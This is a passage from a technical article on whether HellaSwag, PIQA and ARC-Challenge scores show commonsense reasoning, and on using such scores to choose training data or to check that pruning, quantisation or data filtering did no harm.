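Even if the benchmarks had no faulty items and none of their items appeared in the training data, readers would still have to decide what a high score means. Many papers take it as a sign of common sense. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists HellaSwag and PIQA among its tests of commonsense reasoning. *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (2025) also describes HellaSwag as a test of commonsense reasoning, and it describes ARC as a test of reasoning and scientific knowledge.

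Common sense is what psychologists call a construct, a quality that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence for claims about the construct, so validity depends on the claim as well as the test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, to be a generally valid test of school arithmetic, but they are more cautious about using it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

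Many test developers don't closely examine whether a high score shows the ability they meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced tests for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the test was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

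The usual argument from a score to common sense has four steps:

1. Choosing the right option takes commonsense inference.
2. A model can't reliably choose it in any other way.
3. The scoring rule reveals what the model can do.
4. So the model with the higher score is better at commonsense reasoning.

Chizhov and colleagues hold that HellaSwag can serve its purpose only if a high score shows commonsense reasoning, and that a high score doesn't show this. Federiakin (2025) explains in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that developers of educational tests have to rule out other explanations for a result. If one pupil does worse than another on a science test, they must show that the difference comes from knowledge of science and not from mathematical ability, general intelligence or chance.

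### Whether the right answer takes common sense

It is hard to say whether an item requires common sense without defining the term. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) says that researchers built many of these tests ad hoc, with little evidence of a formal theory behind them. Ernest Davis covered more than 100 commonsense tests in a 2023 survey and, according to Chizhov and colleagues, found widespread problems with item quality.

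Many ARC-Challenge questions don't test common sense, because they require science that a person with excellent common sense might never have learned. PIQA and HellaSwag are better tests of common sense, but each covers only part of it. PIQA is about handling objects and has little to do with people's motives. HellaSwag is limited to events that someone filmed or wrote instructions for.

It is also unclear how much inference the items require. Bean and colleagues point out that commonsense tests have trouble separating reasoning from knowledge a model already has. Defenders of the tests can answer that this separation is artificial, because people seldom reason step by step about whether a tin can will inflate. They just know that it won't, and such immediate knowledge is a large part of what "common sense" ordinarily means.

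This is a good answer for PIQA if we claim only that a high score shows commonsense knowledge, rather than reasoning. It helps less with HellaSwag, which is meant to test inference.

### Whether anything else leads to the right answer

A right answer alone on HellaSwag or PIQA is poor evidence that a small model reasoned, because small models get much of their margin above chance on these benchmarks without seeing the context. They may still reason on some questions.

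One reply from defenders is that people also judge answers by plausibility. A reader immediately rejects HellaSwag's ending about vinyl seats, and people would presumably beat chance on HellaSwag if they saw only the endings. If a sense of plausibility is good enough for people, it seems unfair to require more of a model.

But a model can estimate how likely an ending is by itself, P(ending), or how likely it is after a particular opening, P(ending | context). The bathtub ending in HellaSwag's dog-washing item is plausible by itself but not after the item's opening. People get such items right because they judge what is plausible in the given situation. The defenders' reply works for a model only if its estimates also change with the context.

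The other reply is that predicting text well may require a model of the world. Kearns (2026) describes the reasoning in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Text on the internet records the results of human thinking, such as political arguments and mathematical solutions, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modelling those results. A model that always correctly predicted what happens to a dropped glass, a wet match or an overfilled bucket would have to represent something about glass, water and gravity.

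That may be true of an extremely good predictor, but a model with 1 billion parameters is far from perfect, and it can reduce its errors in many ways, such as learning common phrases or facts about objects. The argument shows that training on text can produce knowledge of the world, but not how much of a particular model's score comes from that knowledge.

A better test of this reply would use options whose style doesn't reveal the answer. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The two sentences differ only in their last word, so a model can't rule one out because it is clumsily written. But a model could still succeed because "archer" and "arrow" often occur together.

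### A model that ignores every context

A hypothetical model that ranked sentences perfectly by how plausible they are on their own, ignoring whatever came before them, would put sentences about inflating a tin can or spiders eating grass near the bottom. Its ranking of the possible answers would be the same whether the question was about pillows or campfires.

The scores of real models that saw only the answers give a rough idea of how a perfect judge of plausibility would do. Gemma 3 12B got 77% on PIQA that way, and OLMo 2 32B got 65% on HellaSwag. The perfect judge should do at least about as well, unless those models got much of their success from other clues, such as familiar phrases. It would do much worse on ARC-Challenge, because many options are single words, and without the question, "luster" is no more or less plausible than "hardness". On mirrored pairs, it would get exactly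 half right. The table compares these estimates with the scores of a real small model that saw the contexts.

| Test | Imagined model (%) | Qwen3.5 2B, with context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | about 77 or more | 75 |
| HellaSwag | about 65 or more | 66 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze format | probably not far above 25 | 46 |
| Mirrored pairs | 50 | – |

The imagined model would score about as well on PIQA and HellaSwag as a good base model with 2 billion parameters. It would have a great deal of commonsense knowledge, more than any small model has today. But if it recommended using a trash bag to make a pillow, it would also recommend using one to boil water. It seems wrong to say that such a model reasons about everyday situations, since it doesn't identify the situation it is in.

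Someone who thinks common sense is mainly general knowledge might still credit the model with some common sense, and that disagreement is partly about words. Either way, a model with no access to the situation would score high on two tests that are supposed to require reasoning about it.

Unlike the imagined model, real small models gain something from HellaSwag's contexts. The example shows only that a score of 65% isn't enough to determine how much.

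### What a low score can hide

The third step depends on the scoring rule measuring what a model can do. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from studies of how researchers present questions to models.

Hu and Levy compared reading off a model's probabilities with asking it about language. For the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", the first method is to check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word. The second is to quote the phrase in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the same two words after the question. The second method also tests whether the model understands the question and can apply its knowledge to a quoted sentence.

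Hu and Levy compared two methods of testing a model: prompting it for an answer and reading off the probabilities it assigns. They tried both on six models, including instruction-trained ones with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, using tasks on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Reading off the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. They concluded that a model's failure to answer a prompt correctly isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

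Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether this problem is worse for weaker models. They borrowed the idea of task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the ability a researcher wants to study, from research on children. For example, babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it but can't yet say the word, so a test that required them to speak would miss that they understand it.

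The experiments used 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For number patterns and trick problems, Hu and Frank compared having a model write an answer with having it choose between given answers. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking a model questions about language with measuring the probabilities it assigned directly. Models generally did better with the easier methods, which were choosing an answer and measuring probabilities directly, and the advantage was larger for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick problems. The Pythia models were an exception, because their gap was about the same at most sizes. When the researchers followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training, its abilities also appeared earlier with the easier methods.

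For small models, this supports the harness's usual method. But rare wordings and unseen options can lower the score of a model that has the relevant knowledge, so a low score is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing, especially in the lettered format.

It is reasonable to treat a ranking of two models as fair when they are the same size and had similar training, since both face the same difficulties. This argument is less convincing when one model is larger or has trained for longer, because the same difficulties then lower the weaker model's score more.

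Choosing between given answers can also make a small model seem better at reasoning than it is. One of the trick problems in Hu and Frank's study says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the answer that comes to mind is $3. The larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answers to such problems. The small ones slightly preferred the correct answers, so they scored higher when the program compared only those two options. But they gave much more probability to other, unusual answers, so their higher scores didn't mean that they could solve the problems.

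### Whether the higher scorer reasons better

Hu and Levy suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to text might count as its competence, as opposed to its performance when answering questions. On HellaSwag, though, those probabilities directly measure only how well the model predicts text. A model that scores higher may reason better about everyday events, or it may just be a better language model in general, one that has learned more facts, handles English better and makes better use of the preceding text.

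Psychologists use two checks for this kind of problem. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If HellaSwag and PIQA measure common sense, their scores should correlate more with each other than with scores on a science exam.

For the six base models of up to about 3 billion parameters in the first section's score table, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 3B, the correlations are:

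- 0.98 between HellaSwag and PIQA
- 0.97 between HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge
- 0.93 between PIQA and ARC-Challenge

A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests' scores rise together in a perfectly straight line. HellaSwag scores correlate almost as strongly with scores on ARC-Challenge, the science exam, as with those on PIQA, the other commonsense test. Six models are too few to establish a difference between these correlations, and the scores come from two different set-ups. But Gu and colleagues tested four models of 1 to 1.6 billion parameters in a single set-up, and those models ranked in the same order on all three tests in the cloze format.

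Larger studies find the same pattern across many tests. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores for 77 base models of many sizes. The eight tests they describe include HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, as well as tests of arithmetic, programming and general knowledge. They found that the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for nearly 80% of that variation.

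A simple case shows how much agreement that implies. If k tests have equal variance and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With eight unrelated tests, each component would capture 12.5% of the variation. A share of 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 between every pair. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, so 0.77 is only a guide.

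Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, also found a general factor. According to Kearns, it accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 models, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports an average correlation of 0.82 between eight tests, including HellaSwag and ARC, but used few models, most of them large. Later models tend to be better at everything, which raises all the correlations in such a sample.

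### What the common factor might be

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. He cites an earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, in which the main factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Squaring that gives 0.49, so size accounted for about half of the factor's variation. In Ilić and Gignac's larger sample, size accounted for only a quarter.

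Training computation, which reflects both model size and the quantity of training text, predicts benchmark scores better than size alone. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models with a consistent training recipe, the logarithm of training computation accounted for more than 90% of the variation in their first component. Training loss, the average error in predicting the next token, also falls predictably with more computation, so benchmark scores within a family should rise as the loss falls.

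That argument is indirect, and the relationship is weaker for individual tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that, on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, converting a model's probabilities into an accuracy score weakens the correlation with training computation. Burnell and colleagues' results also count against treating HellaSwag as just another measure of training loss. They found one factor for predicting ordinary text and another for a mixture of tests that included HellaSwag, with a correlation of only 0.43 between them. But they analyzed only 29 language models, and their statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

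Some of the agreement between tests may come from how people run them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 tests on 53 instruction-trained models. Tests meant to measure reasoning and tests meant to measure knowledge often agreed as closely with each other as with tests of their own kind. In one analysis, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

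Desai and colleagues had the models write their answers, so their figures don't carry over directly to small base models. Still, the harness scores HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge in nearly the same way, so some of the agreement among the three benchmarks could come from a skill this method rewards, such as giving well-formed English a high probability.

The common factor behind these correlations could be general reasoning ability, of which common sense is one part. But Krakauer points out that a general factor can exist as a statistical summary of scores without a single mental capacity that causes them. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age. More training could likewise improve a model's spelling, factual knowledge and grasp of everyday events, even if these have little to do with one another.

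If the defender is right, the higher-scoring model may well have better common sense, but mainly because it is better overall. The HellaSwag score would add little evidence about common sense in particular.

The common factor doesn't fully explain the scores, even for small models. In the zero-shot cloze runs of Lee, Jung and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B both scored 63% on HellaSwag, but Qwen was 5 points ahead on ARC-Challenge and Llama was 2 points ahead on PIQA. These differences may reflect the models' training data, though sampling error could explain the PIQA gap.

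Researchers could test whether a model has better common sense than expected from its general quality by comparing models with the same loss on the same ordinary text. If one of them were consistently better at mirrored items, general skill at predicting text would not be a good explanation for the difference.

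## Using the scores to compare training runs and check for lost ability

A developer can use HellaSwag to choose training data even if it doesn't measure common sense. The score helps if the data that gives a small model the higher score usually also gives a large model the better result. A test has predictive usefulness for a decision if acting on its scores tends to produce the outcome the developer wants. A test can have either predictive usefulness or construct validity without the other.

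A score that predicts well across very different models may still rank similar ones incorrectly, just as shoe size predicts reading ability across a whole school but not within a single class. Raising the score directly, for example by adding WikiHow articles to the training data, also may not improve anything else.

### Choosing training data with small models

To choose between two text collections, a developer usually trains a small model on each, then trains the large model on the collection that produced the better small one. Checking how often this works requires training large models on the rejected collections too, which few groups can afford. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 collections, from 4 million parameters up to about 1 billion, which served as the "large" model. They used three seeds for each but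 stopped most of the repeat runs early.

They judged the method by its decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs of collections that the small and large models rank in the same order / all pairs

Twenty-five collections make 300 pairs, and tossing a coin would get about half of them right. Comparing the 150-million-parameter models' average scores on ten tests, including PIQA, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, gave the right answer for about 80% of the pairs, or 240. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the computation that the large one needs.

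Some of the mistakes on the other 60 pairs may be minor, because decision accuracy counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal collections the same as one between a good collection and a bad one. Some errors are also unavoidable, because the large models' scores vary between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some collections.

The group also fitted a curve to the scores of several small model sizes and extended it to predict scores at the large size. For the same amount of computation, none of the eight versions it tried did better than ranking models of one size.

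ARC scores became predictable with little computation, while HellaSwag took much more before the small models' ranking was informative. PIQA was among the tests that gave less reliable predictions at every size tried.

All these figures measure how well one benchmark score predicts another. Magnusson and colleagues counted a collection as better if it gave the large models a higher score on the same tests. If small and large models both get much of their HellaSwag score by recognising human-written endings, they could rank the collections similarly for that reason alone. The 80% figure doesn't show that the chosen collection makes a model better at anything beyond these tests.

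### Why accuracy can stay flat while a model improves

Small models are hard to compare by accuracy partly because it changes only when one option overtakes another. Take a question with two one-word answers and a model that goes through these invented stages:

| Training tokens | Probability of right answer | Probability of wrong answer | Item score | Right answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
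| 10 billion | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0 | 9% |
| 30 billion | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0 | 25% |
| 60 billion | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0 | 43% |
| 100 billion | 0.015 | 0.014 | 1 | 52% |

Between 10 and 60 billion training tokens, the right answer becomes ten times as probable, but the item still scores 0. A much smaller change then raises the score to 1.

A developer can see the earlier progress by averaging the probability of the right answer over all items. A common version corrects for length by taking the average log-probability per character and converting it back into a probability. With the earlier invented log-likelihood of −7.0, "luster" has six characters and gets e^(−7.0/6), or 0.31. Another version, bits per byte, expresses the same information as a cost:

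bits per byte = −log-likelihood of the right answer / (bytes in the answer × ln 2)

For "luster" this is 7.0 / (6 × 0.693), or about 1.7, and lower is better. Neither measure needs extra forward passes, because the harness already computes the log-likelihoods.

Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of the comparisons between large models' accuracy on HellaSwag and ARC by ranking small models with measures based on probability. This took 0.01% of the large model's computation, roughly the amount needed to train a model with 10 million parameters, which is surely too small to have much common sense.

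One of their measures added up the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong. For most small model sizes, it predicted the large models' ranking about as well as the probability of the right answer did. The measure is useful for prediction, but it doesn't measure reasoning, because a model can score well on it without preferring the right answer. The group suggested that it reflects how much text from the test's subject area a model has seen.

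But once the smaller models used more than about a tenth of the large model's computation, accuracy and the right answer's share of the probability both tended to predict the ranking better than the raw probabilities did. That share, shown in the table's last column, takes the wrong answers into account.

### Signal and noise

Whether a small experiment can separate two collections depends on how far apart their scores are and how much each score fluctuates. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a ratio:

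signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation over the last few checkpoints / mean score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal is the spread in scores among models trained with similar amounts of compute, and the noise is the variation in one model's score across its last few checkpoints. Suppose models trained on different datasets score between 36% and 42%, and one model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over its last checkpoints. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 6 / 0.5 = 12.

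Scores can vary between checkpoints of the same run by as much as the differences people want to interpret. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model's training run, ARC-Challenge scores varied by 1.7 points. A developer comparing two runs could have reached a different conclusion about which was better by stopping a little earlier or later.

Across tests, the ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while signal or noise alone was only weakly related to it. The table gives the group's results on the three tests for the *DataDecide* models. The ratios are for 1-billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy is the percentage of pairs that 150-million-parameter models ranked in the same order as the larger ones.

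| Test | Ratio, accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, accuracy | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

Comparing two small models by their ordinary accuracy on HellaSwag or PIQA gives the wrong ranking about a quarter of the time. HellaSwag is less reliable here than ARC-Challenge despite its higher ratio, probably because its scores are very close together at 150 million parameters.

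The jump from 74.3% to 95.3% on HellaSwag may be weaker evidence for bits per byte than it looks, because Heineman and colleagues use the same measure to rank both the small models and the large ones. The 95.3% therefore means that bits per byte in a small model predicts bits per byte in a large one, which may be easier to predict than accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues' results are better evidence because their target was always the large models' accuracy.

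PIQA gained nothing from the change, although its ratio doubled. Even a low-noise ranking at 150 million parameters can be wrong at 1 billion, because a collection that is behind at the smaller size may move ahead at the larger one. Averaging the scores of the last five checkpoints also made little difference on these three tests. With accuracy as the measure, it changed decision accuracy by less than 1.5 points on each.

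### Choosing the set-up itself

The format, the number of solved examples and the scoring rule can all change which training run appears to be best. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared hundreds of combinations of such choices. They used 26 models with the same design and 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of a single language. Models for the same language differed only in their training text, which came either from the web or from machine translation of English. They tested 11 checkpoints of each model on a total of 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish.

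Nobody knows the true ranking of such models, so the researchers used three measures to look for set-ups whose scores had the properties expected of a useful signal.

The first is monotonicity, which is high if scores rise steadily during training:

monotonicity = average over models of ρ(training tokens, score)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint and −1 if it always falls.

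Non-randomness compares the best model's distance from chance with the fluctuation in the scores:

non-randomness = (best final score − chance level) / noise

The noise is the standard deviation over a model's last five checkpoints, averaged over the models.

Ranking consistency is high if the order of the models changes little from one checkpoint to the next:

ranking consistency = average τ(ranking at one checkpoint, ranking at the next)

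Kendall's τ equals twice the share of pairs in the same order, minus 1, so it is closely related to decision accuracy. For the 2-billion-parameter models, the average covers only the second half of training because early rankings are very unstable.

The researchers then compared set-ups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option did better on these measures. They repeated this with checkpoints of three multilingual models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each option won.

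| Option | 2 billion parameters | 7 to 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 93 | 63 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 37 |
| Cloze format | 76 | 61 |
| Lettered format | 20 | 38 |

For the small models, giving five solved examples also worked better than giving none in 70% of comparisons, and using several prompts worked better than using one. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters had only a slight advantage. Subtracting the unconditional log-likelihood moved scores further from chance but made them rise less steadily during training.

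One of the measures favors answer probability partly because Qian and colleagues set the chance level for answer probability at zero. A model therefore counts as far from random if it gives the right answer any appreciable probability, even when it gives a wrong answer a higher one. But answer probability also won about 92% of comparisons on each of the other two measures, which don't depend on a chance level.

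Their most striking example compares two set-ups for ranking six Norwegian models. One used the cloze format and accuracy, and the other used the lettered format and the probability of the right letter. The two rankings had a τ of −0.6, which means they put 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite order. The model trained on the web collection MADLAD-400 came first in one ranking and last in the other. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

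The result can't be attributed to the format alone, because the set-ups differed in five respects, including how they combined the tasks into one score. The second set-up also pairs the best measure for small models with the worst format. Suppose one model gives each of four letters a probability of 0.20 and another gives each 0.10. Neither model ranks the right answer above the others, but the first scores twice as high because it is more likely to answer with a letter.

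The 80 tasks do not include the English versions of PIQA, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. Some of the Finnish tasks are versions of English tests, but others are original, and only the Finnish and Norwegian tasks allowed a comparison of formats. The findings are a reasonable starting point for the English tests, but a developer should check them.

Qian and colleagues also warn that a set-up can score well on all three measures while testing only a narrow ability. For example, the average probability a model assigns to a page of ordinary news text would probably rise steadily during training and rank models consistently, even though it involves no questions.

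### What an unchanged score can hide

Developers also use these tests to show that a change to a model did no harm. They remove some of its training data, delete part of its network or store its parameters in fewer bits, and then report that PIQA and HellaSwag scores have barely changed. This only works if a test's scores fall when the model loses the ability the developer wants to keep.

PIQA scores fall only slightly when a model loses some of its ability to use the goal. Including the goals raised the score of DeepMind's 1.4-billion-parameter model by 6 points. If a change to the model removed a quarter of that gain and affected nothing else, the score would fall by only 1.5 points. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so a developer comparing the scores before and after the change would probably report no meaningful drop.

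HellaSwag is a better check in this respect. Llama 3.2 1B gained 15 points from the contexts, so losing a tenth of that gain would also lower its score by 1.5 points. But HellaSwag has many more items, so a drop of that size is a little over two standard errors even in an unpaired comparison. Losing only a few per cent of the gain would still go unnoticed.

A fall in the score is more informative than a steady score. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) tests methods for removing whole layers from Llama 2 7B, using PIQA, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and several other tests. With the model cut to 5.5 billion parameters, the average score was 52% with the paper's own method and 39% with a rival called SliceGPT. As the pruning got heavier, the rival methods' scores fell especially quickly on ARC-Challenge. The tests can evidently detect severe damage, so they are useful for rejecting a bad method,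 but approving a good one takes more evidence.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Safety researchers face this problem when they try to keep a model from learning something harmful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models. These models did much worse on questions about such threats, and further training on 300 million tokens of related text did not fully restore the knowledge. The paper reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". If that is right, the method is an attractive safeguard for models that anyone can download and modify.

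The group measured unrelated abilities with four tests in the harness's default configurations: PIQA, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and the exam collection MMLU. It treated its test of dangerous knowledge with much more suspicion. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on that test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the group made a version without the questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, and a separate cloze version.

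The same precaution would have been useful for the other tests. A filtered model can still answer guessable questions, which makes the loss of knowledge look smaller than it is. This would make the filter seem less effective on the threat questions and any side effects seem milder on PIQA and HellaSwag.

The overall claim is still plausible. A model has no obvious need for documents about pathogens to learn everyday tasks such as separating an egg, and two of the four tests, MMLU and LAMBADA, are harder to pass on wording alone. MMLU covers 53 subjects outside biology. In LAMBADA, people can guess the missing last word only if they have read the whole passage, so a model that had lost the ability to use a long context should do worse.

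PIQA and HellaSwag add less to this case than you might expect from their names, because an unchanged score mainly shows that the filtered models still predict everyday English about as well as before. That is still useful to know, since a filter that removes more than 8% of the documents could have damaged this ability too.

### Pruning and quantising

A developer who prunes a model (removes some of its parameters) or quantises it can compare the same model before and after, which allows a much more precise test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, built one on top of the harness. Like any paired comparison, it uses only the items whose result changed:

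degradation share = items that went from right to wrong / all items whose result changed

If the change did no harm, about half of the items whose results differ between the two runs should go from right to wrong. Suppose results differ on 100 of PIQA's 1,838 items, with 62 going from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. The score falls by 24 items, or 1.3 points, which is less than one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. But a fair coin would come up heads at least 62 times in 100 only about 1% of the time, so the loss is probably real.

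In the group's experiments, this test could detect losses as small as 0.3 points across several datasets. They calculate that, for typical compressed models, treating the scores as independent overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2. They criticise earlier work that dismissed differences of up to 2 points as negligible without testing for statistical significance.

Rounding errors can change a model's answers when it runs on different hardware, so the number of changed answers isn't by itself evidence of damage. It matters more whether the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

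Even a precise test can miss a loss that appears only when the model has to write an answer. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half of the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on the same factual questions in two forms. The model wrote its answer in one form, and a program compared the log-likelihoods of four options in the other. The model lost 21% of its accuracy when writing and 5% when choosing, as shares of the accuracy it could have lost in each form. It could still choose the right answer but no longer write it for 39% of the Swahili questions it had originally answered correctly both ways, compared with 12% of the English ones.

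Some of these failures may reflect strict marking. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". The researchers counted the second answer as wrong, although it is vaguer than the first but agrees with it.

The pruned model also seemed to have kept most of its knowledge. Pruning lowered its accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when it always generated the most probable next token. But when it generated ten varied answers to each question, at least one was right for 56.3% of the questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. The stable multiple-choice score therefore reflected the model's knowledge fairly well but didn't show that users would get fewer correct answers.

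The smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer too. Multiple-choice tests may therefore detect more of the damage in a small model than in a large one, though the experiments didn't include PIQA, HellaSwag or ARC-Challenge.

Arithmetic can suffer even when the model doesn't have to write anything. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), researchers removed single layers from language models and asked for the result of sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing certain layers near the middle clearly lowered the probability of the right number. Removing some layers also steeply reduced scores on word problems and programming tasks, while scores on a summarisation test held up fairly well. Similarly, the Light variant in *IronLLM* lost far more on school arithmetic than on HellaSwag.

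### Tests that would make the claim stronger

A developer claiming that nothing was lost should first decide how large a loss would matter, then report the range of losses consistent with the data. Failing to find a significant drop isn't enough, since a very small test would never detect one. If 50 PIQA items went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the measured change would be zero, but its 95% interval would extend about 1.1 points in each direction, which is nearly a fifth of the 6 points that DeepMind's model gained from the goals.

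Pairing helps less when the two models come from separate training runs, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Such models disagree on many more items, and some of the difference comes from the random seed. The best remedy is to train several models with the filter and several without, if the budget allows.

Llama 3.2 1B answered about 1,900 HellaSwag items correctly only when it had the context. A developer who modifies the model could also check how many of these items it still gets right. Some of the original correct answers were luck, so this number will fall a little after any change. The developer would need to compare this drop with the drop after a harmless change, such as using a slightly earlier checkpoint. Mirrored items would be even better for this check.

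The gap in log-likelihood between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer could warn of lost ability earlier than accuracy does, for the same reason that probabilities show progress early in training. The gap is more informative here than the probability of the right answer alone, which would also fall if the model had become a little worse at predicting all text.

It also helps to deliberately damage a copy of the model, for example by removing one layer after another, and record when each test score starts to change. If arithmetic scores collapse after two layers are removed but PIQA scores don't change until the sixth, an unchanged PIQA score is little evidence against mild damage. If people will use the model to write answers, the check should also include written answers, at least once the model is large enough to give them in a form that a program can mark.
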